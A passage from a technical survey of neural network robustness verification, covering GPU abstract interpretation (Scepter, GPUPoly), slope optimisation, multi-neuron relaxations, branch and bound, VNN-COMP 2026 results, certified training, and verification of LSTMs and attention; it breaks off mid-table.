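*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a tool that builds on Neuton. The shape of every block depends only on the network's architecture, so Scepter works out all the shapes once and generates a program that only does the arithmetic. The same program works for every image, and for other weights too. General tools work out the shapes again on every run, while the graphics processor sits idle. In a typical batch with DeepPoly, auto_LiRPA copied data back to the main processor 281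 times, Neuton did so 127 times, and Scepter never did.

ELINA's online decomposition also uses structure without losing precision, but it needs unrelated variables. Scepter instead relies on relations that are regular and known in advance.

The team ran DeepPoly with each tool on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. These are the largest networks that the tools completed:

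| Tool | Largest network completed | Neurons | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuton | ResNetTiny | 311,796 | 26 s |
| auto_LiRPA | ResNet18 | 558,080 | 15 s |
| GPUPoly | ResNet34 | 967,680 | 492 s |
| Scepter | VGG-16 | 13,555,712 | 909 s |

Scepter also completed ResNet50, which has 2.94 million neurons, in 190 seconds. None of the other DeepPoly implementations finished on either ResNet50 or VGG-16. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16.

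Scepter's speed advantage is smaller on large networks than on average. It was 5.7 times faster than auto_LiRPA overall, but 28 of the 44 networks have fewer than 10,000 neurons. On networks with 100,000 to one million neurons, it was about twice as fast. The comparison with GPUPoly is also slightly unfair to GPUPoly, which does extra work to account for rounding errors. In exact arithmetic, Scepter is guaranteed to compute the same bounds as the general analysis.

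The result for ResNet50 also depends on running every back-substitution to the end. Singh and colleagues separately tested BoxPoly, the variant that skips back-substitution for neurons that intervals already show to be stable. With it, GPUPoly did finish ResNet50, in 664 seconds, compared with 99 for Scepter. How much the shortcut helps depends on the training, as GPUPoly's times show:

| Network | Training | ε | Full back-substitution | With the shortcut |
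|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | DiffAI | 0.001 | 97 s | 0.2 s |
| ResNet18 | PGD | 0.00004 | 99 s | 36 s |
| ResNet34 | DiffAI | 0.001 | 492 s | 0.4 s |

PGD (projected gradient descent) training uses altered images found by an attack, but does not optimize the network to be provable. With the shortcut, the second ResNet18 took far longer than the first, although its ε was 25 times smaller.

### A finished analysis may prove nothing

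An analysis finishes when it has computed a range for every margin, even if all the ranges are too wide to prove anything. Scepter completed a plain interval analysis of VGG-16 in 2.4 seconds, but that doesn't show whether the bounds are useful.

Singh and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both" of the two largest networks, but they give no number of images there. The regions were also tiny, with ε equal to 0.000075 for VGG-16 and 0.00004 for ResNet50. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are 1/255 apart, or about 0.004. That is about 52 times the first ε and 98 times the second. If ε is measured on that scale, a proof would cover tiny changes in the numbers fed to the network, but neither region would contain any other image that such a file could store.

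Müller and colleagues report how many images their tool proved, which makes their results more informative on this point. They compared GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and back-substitutes only from the outputs. All the networks below had to withstand changes of 8/255 per pixel, and the team used all 10,000 test images of each dataset:

| Network | Neurons | Training | Correctly classified | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by GPUPoly |
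|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,010 | standard | 9,844 | 0 | 7,291 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,000 | standard | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 230,000 | DiffAI | 4,615 | 1,672 | 2,838 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 230,000 | CROWN-IBP | 4,540 | 3,289 | 3,298 |

CROWN-IBP took less than a millisecond per image on every network, but it proved nothing on the two networks with standard training, so DeepPoly's extra precision was essential there. On the network trained with CROWN-IBP, DeepPoly verified only nine more images than CROWN-IBP did. Both CIFAR-10 networks classify fewer than half of the test images correctly, so the high proof rates come with a loss of accuracy.

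Training can change the proof rate more than the choice of analysis does. In 2019, DeepPoly proved 43% of the properties at an ε of 0.3 on a large MNIST network trained with DiffAI. A year later GPUPoly, which has the same precision, proved 91% (8,809 of 9,703) at the same ε on another convolutional network trained with DiffAI.

A faster verifier can prove more properties if it uses the speed to divide the input region into smaller pieces. Singh and colleagues tested this on 80 stability properties of a neural controller for a quadrotor drone. With the same splitting method and DeepPoly bounds, Scepter proved all 80 within 19 seconds each, while auto_LiRPA proved 12 within 25 seconds. Scepter's speed, a median of 6.3 million pieces per second, accounted for the difference, though the controller is much easier to verify than an image classifier.

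### Which is faster, DeepPoly or DeepZ?

Some tasks require so many proofs that only fast domains are usable. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied one such task, in which an attacker may change any three pixels of an image to any value. Their verifier uses larger groups of pixels, chosen so that every possible triple falls within at least one group, and checks each group separately. An image can require up to 75,000 groups.

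An analyser can save time by reusing earlier proofs. Suppose it has shown that every set of values within a certain box at the third layer leads to the right class. If the values for a new group of pixels fit inside that box, the proof is complete and the analyser can skip the remaining layers. This brings back the inclusion test that classical analysers need for loops, but the test takes very little time because the saved descriptions are boxes. FastCert, Das and colleagues' tool, chooses the layers and the number of boxes automatically. It was up to 2.1 times faster than verification without reuse, and 1.13 times faster on average than an earlier fixed scheme.

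The experiments used FastCert with intervals and with DeepZ, but DeepPoly proved impractically slow at this scale. On one fully connected MNIST network with 750,000 checks and no reuse, DeepPoly was 8.08 times slower than DeepZ. DeepZ needed about 80 minutes, so DeepPoly would have needed more than ten hours.

Greater precision would have helped little on that network, which had been trained to resist changes to small patches. Intervals proved 91.7% of the properties and DeepZ proved 89.9%. On the same kind of task with a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, intervals proved 16.2% and DeepZ proved 58.1%.

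The factor of eight should not be taken as a general ratio between the two domains. It comes from a single network, and other measurements give very different results:

| Evaluation | Fully connected networks | Larger convolutional and residual networks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly paper, 2019 | DeepPoly up to 7 times faster | DeepPoly 3 to 10 times slower |
| Scepter, 2026 | DeepPoly 1.4 to 1.9 times slower | DeepPoly 1.1 to 4.4 times faster |
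| Das and colleagues, 2026 | DeepPoly 8 times slower (one network) | not measured |

The order reverses between the first and second rows for both kinds of network. The abstract domains are the same in both rows, but the code and hardware differ. On ordinary processors, Scepter ran DeepPoly 87 times faster than ERAN did, and DeepZ 522 times faster. The 2019 timings therefore reflect how well the team had implemented each domain at least as much as the domains themselves.

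## When the proof fails: tighter relaxations, splitting and training

If DeepPoly cannot raise the lower bound of a margin above zero, either the network assigns another class to some input in the region, or the property is true and the bound is too loose to prove it. Urban and Miné note that users of a static analyser have to check such alarms by other means. With a neural network, the user can search for a bad input, tighten the bounds, split the problem into smaller ones, or train a new network that is easier to analyse.

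### A real counterexample or a loose bound?

A common way to search for a counterexample is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the region and repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers the margin. If a pixel leaves its interval, the attack moves it back to the nearest endpoint. If the attack finds an input with a margin of zero or less, the property is false and no abstract domain can prove it. Otherwise, the true minimum margin lies between the verifier's lower bound and the smallest margin the attack found.

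A failed bound also helps in choosing an input to test. With lower slope 1 for every unstable neuron, back-substitution on the small network gives a lower bound of 2·x1 + 1 on the margin, which is −1 when x1 = −1. But on any input with x1 = −1, both ReLUs in the first layer output 0 and the actual margin is 1. No such input is a counterexample, so the bound is probably too loose.

Counting the unstable neurons also helps. If there are none, the network is affine on the region and the bound is exact, so the input that minimises it is a real counterexample. If there are a handful, an exact method can try every combination of signs. If there are thousands, the bound is probably loose. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that as the region grows, the number of unstable neurons rises rapidly and the relaxations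 get looser.

We can judge how much a failed attack tells us from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then tries to prove the property with CROWN. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples on the 17 benchmarks where it had results, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 on 24 benchmarks. On 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers, each tool found 662 counterexamples.

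PGD did much worse on SoundnessBench, a synthetic set of 60 problems, some with counterexamples that its designers hid from such attacks. SuperSimple found none of these counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN found 45. A failed attack is therefore decent evidence of robustness for ordinary networks, but not for networks that someone may have tampered with.

### Optimising the lower slopes

The way to tighten a bound with the least computation is to choose better lines. DeepPoly picks each lower slope to minimize the relaxation's area, but any slope from 0 to 1 is sound. α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every intermediate set of slopes gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop as soon as the bound is positive.

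On the small network, write λ5, λ6 and λ9 for the lower slopes of the three ReLUs that matter. If the analyser treats x9 as unstable, back-substitution gives the margin a lower bound of

1 − 2·λ9·max(λ5, λ6).

This formula reproduces the earlier results: 1 if λ5 and λ6 are 0, 0.25 with DeepZ's slopes of ½, ½ and ¾, and −1 if all three slopes are 1. In the last case, where the proof failed, the derivative with respect to λ9 is −2, so gradient ascent lowers λ9. At λ9 = 0.4 the bound is 0.2 and the proof succeeds.

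The best slope depends on the property, so each margin can have its own slopes. Each step of the optimisation needs another back-substitution, so α-CROWN takes several times as long as CROWN. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also optimises the slopes used to compute the ranges of the hidden neurons.

Chiu and colleagues separate two kinds of loss to explain what optimal slopes can and cannot achieve. Functional loss comes from replacing the ReLUs with linear bounds over a set of inputs. Geometric loss comes from including inputs in that set that never occur. For one ReLU layer whose inputs fill a box, α-CROWN has no functional loss, so any remaining loss comes from using the box. An unstable ReLU with a positive weight contributes least when its output is 0, which a lower line of slope 0 gives exactly. One with a negative weight contributes least at the upper end of its range,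 where the upper line touches the ReLU.

This loss is especially large when the input region is a Euclidean ball, because the box enclosing it reaches much further from the centre. Chiu and colleagues therefore construct the linear bounds over a tilted ellipsoid as well as a box. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this raised the share of images proved robust by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods. The gain is for Euclidean regions. When each pixel has its own interval, Chiu and colleagues describe ordinary bound propagation as already highly effective.

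### The single-neuron barrier

In the small network, slope optimisation cannot lower the upper bound of 3 for x7, although the true maximum of x7 is 2. The upper line of an unstable ReLU has no adjustable slope, and even a linear program that uses all three sides of both triangles gets 3. In larger networks too, no choice of slopes gives a tighter bound than a linear program with all the triangles as long as the neurons' input ranges stay fixed, because the triangle always lies between the two lines that DeepPoly or α-CROWN chooses.

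In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues solved the triangle relaxation to optimality, which takes far more computation than back-substitution. They still could not close the gap between the robustness they could prove and the robustness measured by attacks. The remaining gap therefore does not come mainly from DeepPoly dropping one side of the triangle. Part of it could in principle consist of counterexamples that the attacks missed.

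At the input (1, 0), x3 and x4 are both 1, so x5 and x6 are also 1. The triangle for x5 nevertheless allows 1.5, because the point (x3, x5) = (1, 1.5) is a weighted average of two points on the ReLU graph, (2, 2) with weight ¾ and (−2, 0) with weight ¼. The triangle for x6 allows 1.5 for the same reason, so the separate triangles together allow x5 + x6 = 3, although the true sum is 2.

Each average is possible on its own, but the two cannot both hold at once. If x3 and x4 are each 2 for three quarters of the weight, they must both be 2 for at least half of it. This is impossible because x3 + x4 is at most 2.

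### Relaxing several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation describes the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs with joint inequalities. For x5 and x6, the smallest convex set containing all pairs of values that occur satisfies x5 + x6 ≤ 2, which gives the exact maximum of x7. Octagons and polyhedra find the same inequality, so the method recovers some of the precision lost in DeepPoly.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) credits the first multi-neuron method, k-ReLU, to a 2019 paper by Singh and three co-authors, whose verifier is called kPoly. k-ReLU treats up to k unstable neurons jointly. PRIMA, from 2022, scales better because it approximates the convex hulls. Both are more precise in practice than single-neuron relaxations.

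Considering only unstable neurons together has a drawback. The maximum of two inputs can be written as

max(x1, x2) = x2 + max(0, x1 − x2).

If both inputs lie in [0, 1], the true upper bound is 1. Because only one neuron is unstable, k-ReLU cannot pair it with another and uses the triangle relaxation, which gives ½·x1 + ½·x2 + ½ and hence a bound of 1.5. Mao and colleagues show that also relating the ReLU to its stable neighbour adds the inequality max(0, x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. The x2 terms then cancel, and the bound is exactly 1.

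Computing joint inequalities for every group of neurons is slow. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a compromise in which a heuristic selects a small subset of neurons for joint bounds, and the rest get single-neuron bounds. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses a related method, cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of neuron values and can connect neurons in different layers.

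### What convex relaxations can express

Can a relaxation ever be exact on a network that computes something interesting? The answer depends on the network as well as the function, because different networks can compute the same function and some are much easier to analyse. Mao and colleagues summarise the earlier theorems:

- **Intervals.** Every continuous piecewise linear function has a ReLU network that approximates it as closely as one likes and on which interval analysis is nearly exact. But for some of these functions, interval analysis is inexact on every finite network that computes them.
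- **Triangles.** With one input, triangles are exact for more functions than intervals. With two inputs, no ReLU network that computes the maximum has exact triangle bounds.

One might hope that multi-neuron relaxations remove the problem if they include enough neurons. Mao and colleagues prove that they do not, and a network with a single input x in [−1, 1] is enough to see why. Its first layer computes

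u1 = max(0, x + 1) and u2 = max(0, x).

As x rises from −1 to 1, the pair (u1, u2) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then in another to (2, 1). The later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − ½|, which is at least ½ everywhere on this path. Any convex set that contains the path also contains the midpoint of its two ends, (1, ½), where the expression is 0. A convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time cannot exclude this point later, however many neurons it relaxes together. Its lower bound is therefore at most 0, and scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

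Relaxing several layers at once handles this example, but it can fail when layers that only copy their inputs separate the two parts of the network. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, there is a network on which even the best relaxation of that many consecutive layers has an arbitrarily large error. Mao and colleagues call this a universal convex barrier. They extend it to sigmoid and tanh, and have formalised all their proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check each step.

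They also prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has some ReLU network on which the best layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation is exact, which is not true of triangle relaxations. The proof adds a few ReLUs at the end of a network to clip its output to the true range. This is not a practical method because it requires knowing the exact range first.

A benchmark in the 2026 competition uses the same freedom to make proofs harder. ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, while the property to be proved stays the same. A failed proof can therefore reflect how a network is written more than how it behaves.

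The barrier theorems concern exact bounds on the worst possible network. A robustness proof needs only a positive lower bound on the margin, so a relaxation with a large error is good enough if the true margin is larger than that error.

### Splitting on signs or inputs

Branch and bound avoids the barrier by dividing the problem. If the bound for the whole region is not positive, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and makes two subproblems, one where the neuron's input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. The ReLU is linear in both. The verifier bounds each subproblem, discards those with a positive bound, and splits the rest again. It finishes when none are left or when it finds a counterexample. If the network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the verifier must finish, but it may need exponentially many subproblems.

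On the small network, splitting on x3 and then on x4 gives four subproblems:

| Signs | Value of x7 | Range over the whole square | Range where the signs hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 ≥ 0, x4 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x3 ≥ 0, x4 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x3 ≤ 0, x4 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x3 ≤ 0, x4 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The upper bound is now exactly 2, but the lower bound is not exact. Plain back-substitution inserts the full interval for every input, which gives the values in the third column. In the first row, it allows x1 = −1, although x3 and x4 cannot both be positive when x1 = −1.

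β-CROWN builds the sign conditions into back-substitution. In the first row x3 and x4 are not negative, so subtracting non-negative multiples of them can only lower the expression:

x7 ≥ 2·x1 − β3·(x1 + x2) − β4·(x1 − x2), for any β3, β4 ≥ 0.

With β3 = β4 = 1 everything cancels and the bound is 0, as in the last column. The verifier uses gradient ascent to find good values for the multipliers and the slopes together. DeepPoly needs the multipliers because it has no meet, and each neuron still has only one lower and one upper line.

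The choice of relaxation affects how many subproblems branch and bound needs. Mao and colleagues consider a network that computes the maximum of d inputs by comparing them one after another. Branch and bound with DeepPoly needs 2^(d−1) subproblems to get exact bounds, while the best layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation gets them without splitting. They conclude that verifiers should try multi-neuron relaxations inside branch and bound. Whether this helps depends on how much longer each bound takes to compute, and fast, loose bounds on many subproblems have so far been hard to beat.

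A verifier can also split the input region by halving the interval of one input. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the drone controller that Scepter verified, but not for networks that take images. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research centre CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on small problems and signs on larger ReLU networks.

### Exact solvers for selected neurons

*Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents RefineZono, which uses exact solvers to tighten the ranges of individual neurons. It encodes the network up to a given layer as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each unstable ReLU, a variable that is 0 or 1 records whether the ReLU passes its input. The solver then minimises and maximises the neuron's value. A tighter range gives the ReLU tighter bounding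 lines or shows that it is stable, which also tightens the bounds in all later layers.

In the paper's worked example, DeepZ bounds the input of one ReLU by [−1.5, 1], and the solver raises the lower bound to −1. With this tighter bound and a similar one at the last layer, the correct output is at least 3.25 and the other at most 3, so the proof succeeds. Without the solver, DeepZ's bounds for the two outputs overlap. DeepPoly would prove this example without the solver, because it can bound the difference between the outputs as one expression, which gives at least 0.75.

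The exact programs become slow in deep layers, so RefineZono uses them for the early layers and the triangle relaxation for later ones. It also limits the time per neuron, since an interrupted solver still returns a valid bound. It gives priority to neurons with wide ranges and large outgoing weights. When the team reversed this order on the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, it proved two fewer images in about the same time. These are some of the results on networks for MNIST:

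| Network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono | Time, DeepPoly | Time, RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 100, DiffAI | 0.07 | 38% | 53% | 53% | 0.3 s | 381 s |
| 6 layers of 100 | 0.02 | 31% | 47% | 67% | 0.2 s | 194 s |
| 9 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 12% | 30% | 38% | 0.9 s | 826 s |
| Convolutional, 3,604 neurons | 0.12 | 7% | 13% | 21% | 6 s | 748 s |
| Convolutional, 34,688 neurons, DiffAI | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 80% | 61 s | 193 s |

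RefineZono beat DeepPoly on six of the ten networks tested and tied on the other four, but it usually took hundreds of times as long. The comparison understates what the solvers could add to DeepPoly, because RefineZono starts from DeepZ's less precise bounds. Singh and colleagues expected a combination with DeepPoly to do better.

RefineZono can also run as an exact method. On a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, it proved one hard property in 227 seconds by splitting the property's input region into 6,300 smaller ones and verifying each. This was more than four times faster than the best earlier verifier.

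### Which methods win the competition

VNN-COMP has grown quickly. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular benchmarks, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer costs 150. Each benchmark counts equally in the final score, so the maximum was 2,400:

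| Place | Tool | Score | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | CROWN bounds, slope optimisation, branch and bound, cutting planes |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,279 | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, slope optimisation, branch and bound |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,814 | zonotopes, branch and bound |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,726 | abstraction combined with clause learning from logic solvers |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the previous year, the best tools propagate linear bounds on a graphics processor inside a branch-and-bound search. These tools therefore compute DeepPoly-style bounds for each subproblem. Zonotopes remain competitive, and PyRAT, which uses them, placed third. Vibecheck combines nearly every method in this field, and its team wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

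The entry SuperSimple makes it possible to estimate how much the search adds to the bounds. It uses CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits. Over all regular benchmarks, it proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The difference varies enormously between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by PyRAT | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples (α,β-CROWN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
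| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 118 | 121 | 29 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 180 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 127 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 54 | 139 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 161 | 387 | 418 | 662 |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 28 | 70 | 96 | 24 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 200 | 0 | 88 | 127 | 33 |

Splitting adds almost no proofs on the malware classifiers but more than doubles the number on the collision-avoidance networks. The zero in the last row is less informative than it looks, because the benchmark's designers had removed every property that plain CROWN could prove. Some of the differences also reflect speed, since SuperSimple ran on a CPU and α,β-CROWN on a GPU.

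Verification of the collision-avoidance networks has become much faster. In the original experiments, some properties took days to check or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Four tools also solved all 100 problems in a benchmark of 3-SAT puzzles encoded as ReLU networks, much like those in the NP-completeness proof. The puzzles have at most 100 variables, so these results do not contradict the theorem.

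The winner proved all 18 properties of a VGG-16 network with 138 million parameters. But some of those properties let only a single pixel change, which makes them much easier to prove than if all 150,528 input values could change.

Some reported proofs are less trustworthy than others. On 200 robustness problems for small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark cannot show whether ACT's results are right, because its designers removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, which is a reason to be cautious about its results here.

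### Training the network to suit the analysis

Certified training, unlike the methods above, changes the network so that a fast analysis can prove more about it. For each training image, the program computes lower bounds on the margins over the whole region and adjusts the weights to raise those bounds. DiffAI does this with zonotopes, while interval bound propagation (IBP) uses only intervals.

Training with intervals often produces better networks than training with tighter relaxations. This is surprising, because tighter relaxations reward the network for its actual robustness. In the GPUPoly experiments, the CIFAR-10 network trained with the mostly interval-based CROWN-IBP had 16% more proved images than the one trained with DiffAI, at almost the same accuracy.

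One proposed explanation is that DeepPoly's choice of slopes can make the objective jump when the weights change only slightly, while interval bounds never cause such jumps. Gradient descent works best when small changes in the weights cause small changes in the objective. On the small network, slopes 0 and 1 are tied for x3 and x4, so a tiny positive bias on both neurons switches their slopes from 0 to 1. The lower bound of the margin then falls from 1 to almost −1, although the network hardly changes.

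Jumps cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepZ's slope, u/(u − l), changes continuously. But it changes fast when the range is narrow, and researchers have suggested that tight bounds are harder to optimise because they are so sensitive to the weights. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, published in 2025 by Balauca, Müller and colleagues, supports both ideas. They average the objective over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and sharp bends, and report that tight relaxations then become useful for training.

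Training can also remove the dependencies that intervals ignore. The interval bound for x7 is loose because x2 raises x5 and lowers x6. If every path from an input to a neuron pushed in the same direction, no effects would cancel and intervals would be exact. Mao and colleagues cite a 2024 result that good interval bounds require strong restrictions on the signs of the weights. These restrictions make the network easy to verify but limit what it can learn, which is consistent with the low accuracy of many networks trained this way.

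Recent methods loosen the restriction by mixing objectives. MTL-IBP combines the loss on attacked images with the loss from interval bounds, so the network does not have to be provable with intervals alone. A stronger verifier then does the proving. Ladner and colleagues give results for six such networks, which they describe as state of the art. For each, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images:

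| Dataset and ε | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
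| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the standard-width network is almost 12 percentage points more accurate than the CROWN-IBP network that GPUPoly analysed in 2020, but its proved share is only 2.5 points higher, even with a much more powerful verifier. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations instead, because these can be exact for functions where triangle relaxations cannot. They say researchers on certified training already use multi-neuron relaxations for verification but not yet for training.

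The timeouts make it hard to tell which training method is better. At 2/255, the verifier proved 60.28% of images robust for the wide network and 66.04% for the standard one. If all the images on which it timed out were robust, the order would reverse, with 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one.

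## Extending the rules to recurrence, attention and feedback loops

DeepPoly's original rules cover affine steps, ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling. Networks that process speech or text also multiply and divide neurons by each other and take exponentials. Each new operation needs linear lower and upper bounds that are proven to hold over the known input ranges, and an interval wide enough to preserve DeepPoly's invariant.

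### A rule for products

Take z = x·y with x in [−1, 2] and y in [1, 3]. Inside this box neither x + 1 nor y − 1 is ever negative, so their product is not negative either. Multiplying out (x + 1)(y − 1) ≥ 0 gives x·y ≥ x − y + 1, which is a linear lower bound with its proof included. The other sides of the box give three more bounds, and the four together are known as the McCormick inequalities:

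| Never negative in the box | Bound on z | Most extreme value in the box |
|---|---|---|
| (x + 1)(y − 1) | z ≥ x − y + 1 | −3 |
| (2 − x)(3 − y) | z ≥ 3x + 2y − 6 | −7 |
| (2 − x)(y − 1) | z ≤ x + 2y − 2 | 6 |
| (x + 1)(3 − y) | z ≤ 3x − y + 3 | 8 |

DeepPoly can keep only one lower and one upper bound for z. The true range of z is [−3, 6], and the first and third rows preserve it. If the second row is used as the lower bound, the analyser must record −7 as the lower end of the interval under the 2019 definition.

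The second row can still be the better choice. It depends on what the network does with z next:

| Quantity | Minimum with x − y + 1 | Minimum with 3x + 2y − 6 | Minimum with their average | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | −3 | −7 | −4 | −3 |
| z − 3x − 2y | −12 | −6 | −9 | −6 |

DeepPoly's smallest-area rule for choosing a ReLU slope can't decide between the two lower planes here, because both lie below z by an average of 1.5 over the box, and their average gaps are equal on any other box too. Every weighted average of the two planes is also a valid lower bound, so a verifier can optimise the weight for the property being proved, as α-CROWN does with ReLU slopes.

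### LSTM gates

An LSTM reads a sequence one frame at a time and carries a memory from each frame to the next. Its gates multiply other values by sigmoids to control how much of each value gets through, which produces terms such as σ(x)·tanh(y) and σ(x)·y, where σ is the sigmoid. Bounding the sigmoid and the tanh separately and then applying the product rule would add error at each step, so PROVER, the verifier from *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, bounds each combined term directly.

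No formula gives the best planes for these terms, so PROVER finds them numerically. It samples 100 points in the box and solves a small linear program for the plane that stays below the function at all of them with the least total gap. That plane may still rise above the function between the samples, so PROVER computes the largest violation exactly and lowers the plane by that amount. The largest violation must lie at a corner, at a point on an edge where the derivative along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both derivatives are zero. For σ(x)·tanh(y), finding the interior points requires solving a degree-four equation. For σ(x)·y, any such interior point is a saddle, so only the boundary needs checking.

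Such a bound is easy to get wrong on paper. The article's own small example gives 0.04·o + 0.46·c + 0.01 as a lower bound for σ(o)·tanh(c), with o in [0.4, 1.6] and c in [−0.79, 0.62]. At o = 1.6 and c = −0.79, however, this plane is at −0.29, which is above the function's value of −0.55. This may be a typing error, and it does not affect the general method.

PROVER can also compute five planes per term, by sampling the whole box and four triangles within it, and then learn the best mixture of them by gradient descent. On an LSTM that reads MNIST digits in four frames, with ε = 0.013, learning the mixture raised the share of images proved robust from 39% to 89%.

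Speech recognisers add another difficulty, because they square the signal's frequency components and take logarithms before the network sees them. If x lies in [1, 4], the tangent to x² at the midpoint, 5x − 6.25, is a sound lower bound, but it is negative at x = 1, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. PROVER tilts the line to roughly 4x − 4, so that it stays just above zero over the whole range. Replacing the linear bounds for squares and logarithms with intervals reduced the share of spoken digits PROVER could verify from 70% to 20% at one noise level.

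These proofs cover only very quiet noise. On a classifier for 35 spoken words, with two LSTM layers of 50 units, PROVER proved 46% of the recordings robust to noise at −100 decibels, which means that each sample may change by at most one hundred-thousandth of the loudest sample's amplitude. The steps in a 16-bit sound file are at least three times as large, so no change this small could produce a different 16-bit recording.

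### Attention

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, represent each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector. In an attention head, every token gets a query, a key and a value, which are affine functions of its vector. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one's query and the other's key. The softmax function then turns the scores s_1, …, s_K into positive weights that add up to 1,

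a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i),

and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. An analyser therefore has to deal with products twice, with a softmax in between.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves the first step. An earlier verifier always used the same one of the two McCormick planes on each side. The paper's tool, BuFFeT, uses a ReLU to express the better of the two planes. The slope of the ReLU's lower line then becomes the weight between the planes. One version chooses this slope by DeepPoly's area rule, and another optimises it.

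The published formulas compute the range of that ReLU's input from the same box, which always makes the range symmetric about zero. In the example above, the difference between the lower planes is 2x + 3y − 7, which ranges over [−6, 6]. Under these formulas the area rule always ties, so the gains Liu and colleagues report for this version must come from how the code breaks ties or from ranges computed differently.

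The optimised version has no such problem. The team tested it on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, using 140 problems for each of ten models. Each problem let one word's vector move by up to ε, measured as the sum of the absolute changes. BuFFeT did about as well as the earlier verifier on one layer, but with six layers the largest ε it could prove was up to 3.6 times the earlier verifier's. Such a proof covers replacing the word with a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies within ε of the original.

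*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves a narrower problem exactly for the softmax. Given an interval for each of K scores, it finds the minimum of Σ c_j·a_j, where the a_j are the softmax outputs and the c_j are fixed numbers. The sum is monotone in each score when the others are held fixed, so the minimum occurs with every score at an end of its interval, which leaves 2^K combinations. But the minimum puts the scores with the smallest c_j at their upper ends and the rest at their lower ends, so after sorting by c_j only K + 1 candidates remain.

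As an example, let three scores each lie in [0, ln 2], so that their exponentials lie in [1, 2], and let the c_j be 0, 1 and 4:

| Scores at their upper end | Exponentials | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1, 1 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
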